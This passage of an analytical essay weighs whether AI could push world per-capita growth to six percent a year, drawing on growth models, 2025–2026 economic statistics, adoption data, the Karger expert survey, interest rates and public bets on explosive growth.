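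The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. In the model, AI also has only a small effect on research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up just 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because physical tasks still slow research down and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. At least two economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate AI's effect on research. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what AI was already doing.

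The omission of robots matters less than it seems for the six percent claim. A 47 percent gain in output from AI would raise a decade's average growth from two percent a year to six. In the extreme scenario, the United States has achieved most of that gain by the start of 2030, and at the 2029 growth rate it would achieve the rest during 2030. Even if AI then stopped adding to growth, the decade's average would still be about six percent.

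If AI did all cognitive work at the extreme scenario's gain per task, and everyone it displaced had found another job, the model's formulas would put output at about 2.4 times the level without AI. Jones and Tonetti's gain is much smaller, at 48 percent, and assumes an elasticity of 0.3 and no extra capital. Much of the difference between a brief speedup and decades of fast growth therefore comes from two numbers that nobody has measured well for AI.

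### Epoch AI's GATE model

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects 14 forecasts. The most dramatic comes from GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues built at Epoch AI. Korinek and his co-authors choose how fast AI improves and spreads, whereas in GATE both depend on investment. Spending buys computing power, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. With the standard settings, gross world product in the model is growing by 30 percent a year by 2035.

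The weakest part of GATE is its treatment of investment. It assumes a planner who knows how AI will develop and invests whatever amount is best for households over their lifetimes. The planner would have put about $25 trillion into AI in 2025, more than 25 times what the world now spends on AI chips and data centres in a year. Real investors don't know whether the payoff will come, and they can't direct the whole world's savings.

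GATE's builders meant it to give qualitative insight, and Erdil does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. The model is more useful for what it implies about partial automation. In one published result, the world economy grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. In another, presumably with different settings, growth exceeds 20 percent at 30 percent automation. Anthropic's extreme scenario also gives double-digit growth when AI does about 30 percent of the work. The two models therefore differ less in how much widespread automation would raise growth than in how soon it could happen.

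### The forecasts side by side

Several institutions have made forecasts between these extremes. The OECD starts from a 30 percent cost saving per task. It then adds the benefit to industries that buy from more productive ones and subtracts the drag from slow-growing industries taking up more of the economy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank (ECB) apply Acemoglu's method to Europe. Goldman Sachs expects a boost like the one from electric motors or personal computers. Korinek and Suh (2024) instead model what happens if AI can do all human work within 20 years.

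The table shows how many percentage points AI would add to annual growth. AI does not change the population in these forecasts, so an extra point of total growth is also an extra point of per-capita growth. The Korinek–Suh and GATE rows exclude ordinary growth, whereas Cunningham's own list includes it.

| Forecast | Country | Period | Measure | Points added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | Ten years | Total GDP | 0.1–0.2 |
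| Penn Wharton Budget Model | United States | To 2035 | Total GDP | 0.15 |
| IMF, 2025 | Europe | Five years | Productivity | 0.2 |
| ECB, 2025 | Euro area | Ten years | Total factor productivity | 0.3 |
| OECD, 2025 | United States and Britain | Ten years | Output per worker | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World | Ten years | Total GDP | 0.7 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | United States | Ten years after wide adoption | Output per worker | 1.5 |
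| Merali | United States | Ten years | Productivity | 1.8 |
| Baily and co-authors, 2023 | United States | First ten years | Productivity | 2.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | United States | 2029 | Total GDP | 0.4 |
| The same, substantial | United States | 2029 | Total GDP | 3.4 |
| The same, extreme | United States | 2029 | Total GDP | 13.4 |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | Model economy | Full automation within 20 years | Total output | About 16 |
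| GATE, 2025 | World | By 2035 | Gross world product | About 27 |

The low forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Penn Wharton and IMF forecasts both reuse Acemoglu's 23 percent figure for adoption. The high forecasts also share assumptions. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, projects GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years, using a productivity assumption from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his co-authors.

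Most of the low forecasts also date from before AI agents became common, and they deliberately assume that AI's abilities stay fixed or improve slowly. They are reasonable estimates of the effect of the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 as they spread. They were not meant to cover machines that can do most office work, so they cannot rule out faster growth from such machines.

### What six percent worldwide would take

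Even 15 percent growth in the United States would not lift world growth to six percent on its own, because the country produces only about a quarter of world output. Other countries will probably gain less from the same technology. The OECD expects gains in several other rich economies to be up to 50 percent smaller, because they have fewer industries that suit AI and adopt it more slowly. If growth in the rest of the world rose by half as many percentage points as in the United States, a world average of six percent per person would require growth of about 8.4 percent in the United States and 5.2 percent elsewhere, sustained for a decade.

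By a rough estimate from Anthropic's model, world output would end the decade 47 percent higher than it otherwise would if AI did nearly a third of the world's paid work at less than half the present cost, and the people it displaced found other jobs. This is the extreme scenario applied to every country, but over ten years instead of less than four.

Cognitive jobs make up 62 percent of employment in the United States, so AI could do a third of all work there without automating any physical work. Countries where most people farm, build or sell goods in person have much less cognitive work to automate. Automating a third of the world's work would require either automating nearly all cognitive work in richer countries or using cheap robots in poorer ones, where low wages make robots hardest to justify.

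## World economic statistics and the spread of AI

World output per person is growing by two to three percent a year, about as fast as before the AI boom. Productivity in the United States is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but the country's clearest gain from AI so far comes from building data centres. World growth would reach six percent only if people produced far more by using AI and the gains spread to most of the world economy within a few years.

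### Current and record growth

In October 2026, the IMF forecast that gross world product would grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027, after 3.5 percent in 2025 (KBC, *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*, 2026). Subtracting population growth of about 0.9 percent leaves 2.2 percent per person in 2026 and 2.5 percent in 2027, after 2.6 percent in 2025. The IMF weights countries by their output at purchasing power parity. The World Bank and the United Nations mostly use market exchange rates for their headline forecasts, which usually gives a lower figure.

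In the World Bank's series, which starts in 1960, world per-capita GDP grew fastest in 2021, at 5.5 percent, and the fastest decade was 1963–1973, at about 3.2 percent a year. For the six percent claim to hold, average growth over ten years would therefore have to be higher than growth in any one year of that record.

World GDP grew by an average of 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, according to NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). That is faster than current growth, but population was growing by about 1.2 percent a year, so GDP per person grew by about 2.5 percent, almost the same as the average for 2025–2027.

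The war in the Middle East that began in February 2026 has held growth down, and the IMF credits AI investment with offsetting the damage, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). In January, before the fighting started, the IMF expected growth of 3.3 percent for 2026, so the war does not explain the absence of a large acceleration. The IMF's forecasts rely heavily on recent trends and would probably miss a sudden jump in growth, but no jump has appeared in the data so far.

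### Nordhaus's six signs

William Nordhaus's history of lighting showed how little a cheap input can add to growth. He also proposed tests for an approaching economic singularity, a sharp and continuing acceleration in growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), whether this happens depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. One simulation, described in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, holds labour constant, lets capital improve by 10 percent a year and sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

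A simplified version shows why. Suppose information capital earns a share *s* of all income, and its quantity grows as fast as output. Output then grows at

*g* = *q* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

where *q* is the rate at which the capital improves. The share itself grows by *q* × (1 − 1/*σ*) a year, where *σ* is the elasticity. With Nordhaus's numbers, that is 2 percent a year. If the share starts at 20 percent, output grows by 2.5 percent a year at first. Growth reaches 6 percent after 31 years, when the share is 37.5 percent, and becomes infinite after about 80 years, when the share reaches 100 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share would instead shrink by 10 percent a year and growth would fade. Jones and Tonetti's finding that computers now earn a smaller share of American business income than in the late 1990s fits the lower elasticity better, though their data end before most of the AI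 boom.

Nordhaus derived six trends that should appear in economic statistics if a singularity were approaching. In the data available to him, four moved in the opposite direction. The other two, capital's share of income and the importance of information capital, were rising, but so slowly that he thought a singularity unlikely before 2100.

| Sign | Nordhaus's result | US data for 2025 and 2026 |
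|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it was slowing | Partly: 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, slowly | Yes: labour's share is the lowest since 1947 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No | No: computer prices are rising |
| The capital stock outgrows output | No | Unclear: investment is booming mainly in AI |
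| Information capital becomes a larger part of the stock | Yes, slowly | Yes, probably faster than before |
| Wages grow faster | No | No: real hourly pay rose 1.0% in a year |

The figures for productivity, pay and labour's share come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). US productivity growth has picked up since the 2010s but has not kept accelerating as AI has spread. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives the bureau's revised figures for productivity growth as 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent, below the 2.8 percent average of 1995–2004.

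The bureau's latest figure for productivity growth will probably rise, because the Commerce Department has since raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). If hours worked stay the same, that would bring productivity growth over the year to about 2.4 percent. But The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new data on software prices. When statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more real output, so a change in one price series can look like a small acceleration in growth.

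Labour received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter. The other 47 percent includes taxes on production and depreciation of equipment as well as profit. AI chips lose value quickly, so the owners of capital gain less than the fall in labour's share.

Even computers currently fail the price test. Their prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter after falling for decades, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, describe the boom as a technology shock in which each generation of equipment is cheaper and more powerful than the last. Both can be true because demand for chips can exceed supply for a while even as chips improve. A lasting shortage would slow the growth in machine workers on which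 forecasts of fast economic growth depend.

The capital stock is growing more slowly than investment figures suggest. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But the existing stock is worth roughly three times annual GDP. Five of the largest technology companies invested $230 billion in the quarter, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP at an annual rate. Even if they spent all of it in the United States, it would add only about 1 percent a year to the stock, before subtracting the chips that wear out. Spending on other kinds of equipment has barely grown in two years, and construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

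Slow wage growth counts against Nordhaus's model more than against the six percent claim. In his simulation, wages rise because capital makes workers more valuable. In Hanson's 2001 model, wages fall once machines can replace people, while output grows faster than ever. Pay lagged behind productivity over the past year, which is compatible with the early stages of Hanson's model but could also have many causes unrelated to AI.

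### How spending on AI enters GDP

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) says that new technologies usually improve and get cheaper first, then firms adopt them and invest, and national productivity rises only later. Building AI can therefore speed up a country's growth before the country gains much from using it.

GDP covers only production inside a country, so statisticians subtract imports. Analysts estimate that computer equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). If an American company builds a $10 billion data centre and imports all of that equipment, investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $7.5 billion, so US GDP rises by only $2.5 billion.

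Economists disagree about AI's contribution to American growth mostly because they treat imports differently. Some credited AI investment with 92 percent of growth in 2025 and others with 39 percent, while Goldman Sachs put the effect at "basically zero". An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5 percent average growth in the first three quarters to AI-related sectors. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment, before subtracting imports, equalled half of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

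The net effect also varies greatly from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by Soto and his co-authors, economists at the Federal Reserve. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending added 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth and imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of total growth.

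Analysts cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US GDP growth in the third quarter. This subtraction mostly cancels spending that statisticians have already added as investment, so the article's conclusion that AI investment is holding back the American economy is misleading. Companies had also brought some purchases forward to avoid a tariff due in December.

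For the world as a whole, imports cancel out because one country's imports are another's exports. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports that the IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7 percent in 2026.

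Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is now nearly 1 percent of gross world product. If it has grown by about 70 percent in a year, the increase has added at most about 0.4 percentage points to world growth. The contribution is smaller to the extent that chip prices rose or data centres took workers and materials from other projects. The National Memo notes reports of American businesses that cannot find construction workers.

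Construction alone could not sustain six percent growth. To add four percentage points to growth each year for ten years, spending on AI would have to rise to about a third of gross world product. Long before then, investors would need large returns from the people and firms that use AI.

### Output gained by using AI

Sales of AI services are a poor measure of those returns. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, but an accounting firm's is a business cost, and GDP rises only if the firm produces more or the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. At $345 billion a year, AI revenue is only about 0.3 percent of gross world product. The benefits to users could be much larger, but they would then have to appear in the output of the industries that use AI.

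Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, studied a group of white-collar industries that produce more than 40 percent of US GDP with 20 percent of the country's workers (Axios, *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy*, 2026). Employment in these industries has fallen by 1.9 percent since November 2022, while their output has kept growing. Private employment in other industries rose by 4.1 percent. Levanon argues that the white-collar group has become the main source of the national pickup in productivity.

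Gains from AI should appear there first, but the timing suggests that AI was not the original cause. Employment peaked in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, before firms could have reorganised around it. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reports that Goldman Sachs had found the pickup strongest in technology, research, engineering and consulting, but thought it too early to credit AI with all of it. Older investments in cloud computing and online commerce may explain part of it.

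The IMF is similarly cautious about the world economy. It says investment has run ahead of any widespread rise in productivity, and that it "remains to be seen" whether AI will make productivity grow faster.

### The missing office jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. Extending that trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

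White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings for beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the economy as a whole. This difference is better evidence that AI has had an effect than the total of missing jobs, which depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. The report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

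Even if AI accounts for all the missing jobs, its effect on GDP so far is small. Those jobs equal about 1 percent of American employment. If AI did all the work those people would have done, and all of them found average jobs elsewhere, GDP would be about 1 percent higher. Spread over the three and a half years since April 2023, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year. If they found no other work, the gain would be smaller, because firms would produce the same output with fewer people.

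### How fast the leading economies would have to grow

World growth is the average of each country's growth, weighted by its share of world output. If advanced economies produce 40 percent of output at purchasing power parity, and the rest of the world grows by 4 percent a year, then reaching total growth of 6.9 percent requires advanced economies to grow by

(6.9 − 0.6 × 4) / 0.4 = 11.25 percent

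The 40 percent share is now slightly too high. For 2026, the IMF forecasts growth of 2.1 percent in advanced economies, 3.7 percent in the others and 3.1 percent overall, which implies a share of about 38 percent for the advanced group. Its 2027 figures imply almost the same share. At that share, advanced economies would have to grow by 11.6 percent, more than five times their current rate.

That is the requirement for the first year. As the faster group grew, its share of world output would rise, so a constant rate of 10.5 percent would be enough to bring the decade's average to 6.9 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other groups, using approximate shares and assuming that all other countries grow by 4 percent a year.

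| Economies that speed up | Share of world output | Growth needed in the first year | Constant growth needed over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% | 23% | 16.5% |
| All advanced economies | 38% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Advanced economies and China | 58% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| Advanced economies, China and India | 67% | 8.3% | 8.1% |

The first row is too generous, because other advanced economies currently grow by much less than 4 percent. At market exchange rates, advanced economies produce about 60 percent of world output, so they would need first-year growth of only 8.8 percent. The claim is therefore easier to meet at market exchange rates if AI mainly benefits rich countries, and at purchasing power parity if poorer countries grow faster.

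Taiwan shows that an advanced economy can grow by more than 10 percent in a year, but its growth comes from selling hardware to the rest of the world, and advanced economies could not all grow that way at once. India's forecast growth of 7 percent already matches the required world rate, largely through catch-up, but India produces less than a tenth of world output. China, the largest economy at purchasing power parity, is forecast to grow by only 4 percent in 2027.

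So far, the AI boom has made world growth more concentrated. 32 countries now account for 95 percent of that growth, compared with 54 in the IMF's April forecast. The United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net AI-related imports in 2025. The war has added to this concentration by pushing several oil producers into recession, but the IMF also finds a widening gap between countries that supply or build AI and those that do neither.

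### Who uses AI

Using AI requires much less equipment than building it, so the gains from using it could spread further than the gains from building it. Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Among working-age people, the share using it was 24.7 percent in richer countries and 14.1 percent in poorer ones. The United States builds the most AI but ranked far from the top, at 28 percent, compared with 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates.

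Estimates of how many people use AI depend heavily on what counts as use. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans and 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. A Gallup survey two months earlier found that only 19 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a week. The broader figures include people who occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email, though such use adds almost nothing to national productivity.

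AI has spread much faster than earlier technologies by any of these measures. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. A chatbot can reach a new country almost immediately because it runs on phones and networks that people already have.

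Late arrival is only part of the delay. Later work by Comin and Mestieri found that poor countries had begun adopting new technologies closer to when rich countries did, but that the gap in how intensively they used them had widened. AI could easily follow the same pattern. The software company that He and colleagues studied spent about $10,000 a year per developer on its main AI tool, roughly two thirds of the world's average output per person. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, which will help, but saving labor saves less money where wages are low. Poorer countries also have less office work for AI to do.

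A delay of a few years in AI's spread could determine whether world per-capita growth exceeds 6 percent. Suppose AI raised growth in advanced economies to 8 percent a year, while other countries kept growing by 4 percent until they too reached 8 percent. If that took them two years, world growth over the decade would average about 7.5 percent, above the required 6.9. If it took five years, the average would be 6.8 percent, just below the requirement. If it took ten, the average would be 5.7 percent, or about 4.8 percent per person.

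## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms, interest rates and bets

Most economists expect American growth to stay close to its recent pace. Even if AI soon outperforms people at most tasks, they expect growth of only three to four percent a year. Some AI researchers expect far more, and one has bet money on it. Interest rates suggest that investors do not expect a boom, but rates would hardly change if investors thought six percent growth was merely possible.

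### The Karger survey

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups about the future of the American economy: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants spent an average of eight hours on it.

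Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those on the invitation list, and only two came from the list's group of famous economists. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and location, which changed the growth forecasts only modestly.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

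- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid progress.** AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The summary in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* adds that AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

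An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not firms had started to use it.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more.

Participants then forecast growth in two ways. An unconditional forecast is a person's best guess, allowing for how likely they think each scenario is. A conditional forecast assumes that one scenario has come true. Conditional forecasts can help explain why two people give the same unconditional forecast of 2.5 percent growth. One may think AI will disappoint, while the other thinks it will succeed but make little difference to GDP.

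The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly growth in total US GDP. "AI experts" combines company employees and policy researchers. The last column shows the range that the typical participant thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure.

| Group | Median chance of rapid progress | Unconditional, 2025–2029 | Unconditional, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, 2045–2049 | 80% range for 2045–2049 if rapid |
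|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 19% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. Those eight ranged from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The economists' conditional forecast of 3.5 percent would be a large change by recent standards, though below the 1951–1973 average of 4.1 percent. It would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than their unconditional forecast does.

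The AI experts disagree widely, which the medians don't show. If progress is rapid, a quarter of them expect growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s, and another quarter expect about 3 percent or less.

### Why economists expect so little from so much AI

In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress could reduce growth, through social unrest or because many people would stop working. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. This is partly why they forecast that labour productivity would grow faster than GDP, at 4.0 percent a year.

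The economists' forecasts also assume slow adoption. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, even though the scenario assumes that machines are already as cheap and reliable as people in 2030.

The forecasts of 2001 to 2005 failed, which is a good reason for such caution. But past technologies did not outperform people at most tasks, so they may be a poor guide to this scenario. Karger and colleagues also suspect that participants stayed too close to historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. Participants who forecast the highest growth tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

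### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts. For growth in 2025–2029, about 79 percent of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 5 percent comes from their uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounts for another 16 percent, and disagreement about how fast AI will progress for only 0.3 percent.

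Cunningham had concluded the opposite from published forecasts, that people disagree mainly about future AI and much less about economics. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the median economist's growth forecasts for different AI scenarios are close, at 2.0 percent if progress is slow and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Even strong disagreement about which scenario will happen therefore cannot change a growth forecast much.

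In a worked example in the paper, two imaginary forecasters expect 6 and 8 percent growth if progress is rapid, and about 2 percent otherwise. Differences between the scenarios account for 89 percent of the variance. The 0.3 percent figure therefore depends on economists' shared belief that better AI would raise growth only modestly, and it isn't evidence that the belief is correct.

The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it may also hide some disagreement about AI. One person may picture machines slightly better than people, while another pictures machines that keep improving after 2030.

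Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. When Anthropic put the American public's expectations about AI into its economic model, the median result was 5.3 percent growth. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.4 percent.

### From American GDP to world income

The survey covers total US GDP, whereas the six percent claim is about world GDP per person. If the US population grows by about half a percent a year, total growth of 3.5 percent is about 3 percent per person, and six percent per person requires total growth of about 6.5 percent.

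The median economist's unconditional forecast for American growth in 2045–2049 is 2.5 percent, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 5.0 percent. Fitting a bell curve to those two numbers implies a roughly 2 percent chance that growth exceeds 6.5 percent. The same method gives a little over 10 percent if AI progress is rapid. World growth of six percent per person would be harder to reach, because the gains would have to spread far beyond the United States.

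However, the survey's questions cover only 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, leaving out the years that matter most for a claim that must come true by 2044. Karger and colleagues drew a straight line between the two periods. Every number in the table would be compatible with a burst of growth in the 2030s that had faded by 2045.

### AI progress since the survey closed

AI has already reached part of the rapid scenario. In mathematics, at least, it now does in days or months what used to take years. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a problem 167 years old. The proof is about 250,000 pages long, so mathematicians will need a while to check it. A month earlier, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results from an internal model, though it has since retracted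 some of them.

AI research is speeding up as well. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress.

Robots are much further behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on explosive growth, expects robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. Even in the moderate scenario, robots wash dishes that fast. AI has therefore not overtaken the rapid scenario as a whole, but a 14 percent chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 now looks too low. Participants who departed from the scenarios' wording mostly expected this combination of fast progress in mental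 work and slow progress in robotics.

Even if the economists were certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. A second group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the main survey's figure, but forecast the same 2.5 percent growth for 2025–2029. The forecast for 2045–2049 was somewhat higher, at 3.0 percent. The panel has different members, which may explain part of the difference.

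Short-term forecasters don't expect an acceleration either. Large Wall Street firms forecast US growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, down from 2.6 percent in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). Goldman Sachs' chief US economist doesn't expect AI to start displacing workers faster until at least 2028.

### Forecasters with a track record

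Forecasting platforms ask people to estimate the probability of future events and score their estimates once the outcomes are clear. The superforecasters in the survey earned their title through scored forecasts. Most had finished in the top 2 percent of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others had done very well on the platform Good Judgment Open.

The superforecasters' central forecasts are close to the economists', but a quarter of the superforecasters see at least a one-in-ten chance that, if AI progress is rapid, American growth will reach about 12 percent in the late 2040s.

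The forecasters' record deserves some weight, but it comes from geopolitical questions with much shorter horizons. Nobody has a record of accurately forecasting growth twenty years ahead. Platform estimates of world growth in the 2040s have the same weakness, because users won't lose points for bad forecasts until then.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have much more money at stake than survey participants. If they expected fast growth, long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation) should be high, because people who expect to be richer save less and firms borrow more for new machines. By Hanson's 1998 rule, lasting per-person growth of six percent a year instead of two would raise real returns from about 5 to about 9 percent.

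Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). They found that real interest rates tend to be higher where growth is faster, and concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within thirty years.

Current interest rates still give no sign that investors are confident of a boom. American mortgage rates are near 7 percent, and Wall Street forecasts put underlying inflation at about 2.5 percent in late 2027. That makes the real mortgage rate about 4.5 percent, and the US government borrows at a lower rate. If investors were sure that six percent growth was coming soon and would last, rates should be several percentage points higher.

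Low interest rates are much weaker evidence against a modest chance of fast growth. If growth were six percent instead of two in ten of the next thirty years, Hanson's rule implies that real rates would be four percentage points higher in those years, which would raise the thirty-year average by about 1.3 points. If investors give this a 20 percent chance, the thirty-year rate should be only about 0.27 points higher. Explosive growth would raise rates far more, so low rates are stronger evidence against it.

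Many other things can move rates by a quarter of a point. Most economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise its rate two or three times in the next four months because of inflation. The OECD expects inflation of 4.1 percent in the G20 economies in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OECD Nudges Up 2026 Global Growth To 2.9% On AI Surge* (2026).

The AI boom can also raise interest rates without raising growth. Goldman Sachs expects American spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2027 (*AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, 2026), and companies are funding more of it with debt. This borrowing pushes rates up whether or not the investments pay off. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, says AI is already visible in the bond market (Geo News, *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy*,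 2026), but the effect could come from this borrowing as easily as from an expectation of faster growth.

Other fears about AI would distort the interest-rate signal in both directions. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may save more, which lowers rates even if average income is about to rise sharply. People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe have less reason to save, which raises rates.

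Some Federal Reserve officials have concluded nearly the opposite, that productivity gains from AI justify lower rates, as Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* notes. They may be right for a few years if cheaper production reduces inflation, because the central bank can then set a lower short-term rate, but the argument about growth concerns real rates over decades. Klement also thinks the gains experts expect from moderate AI progress, 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, are too small to justify a cut.

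### Two bets on 30 percent growth

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made two public bets on explosive growth, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan sets out the terms of both in the Bet On It post *Explosive Growth Bet*.

Barnett wins the bet with Caplan if, by January 1, 2043, gross world product in any year is more than 30 percent above its previous peak. The bet with Sanders has the same condition, but Barnett also wins it if the world's energy use rises that much. Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500, and Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000. The stakes are in American shares at July 2023 prices, because $2,000 in cash could be a trivial sum after explosive growth.

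At four-to-one odds, Barnett breaks even if the chance of winning is 20 percent. Barnett presumably thought the chance was higher, since the winnings would arrive when everyone was already rich and extra money mattered less. Sanders and Caplan presumably thought it was lower. But the sums are small, and people also make public bets to draw attention to their views.

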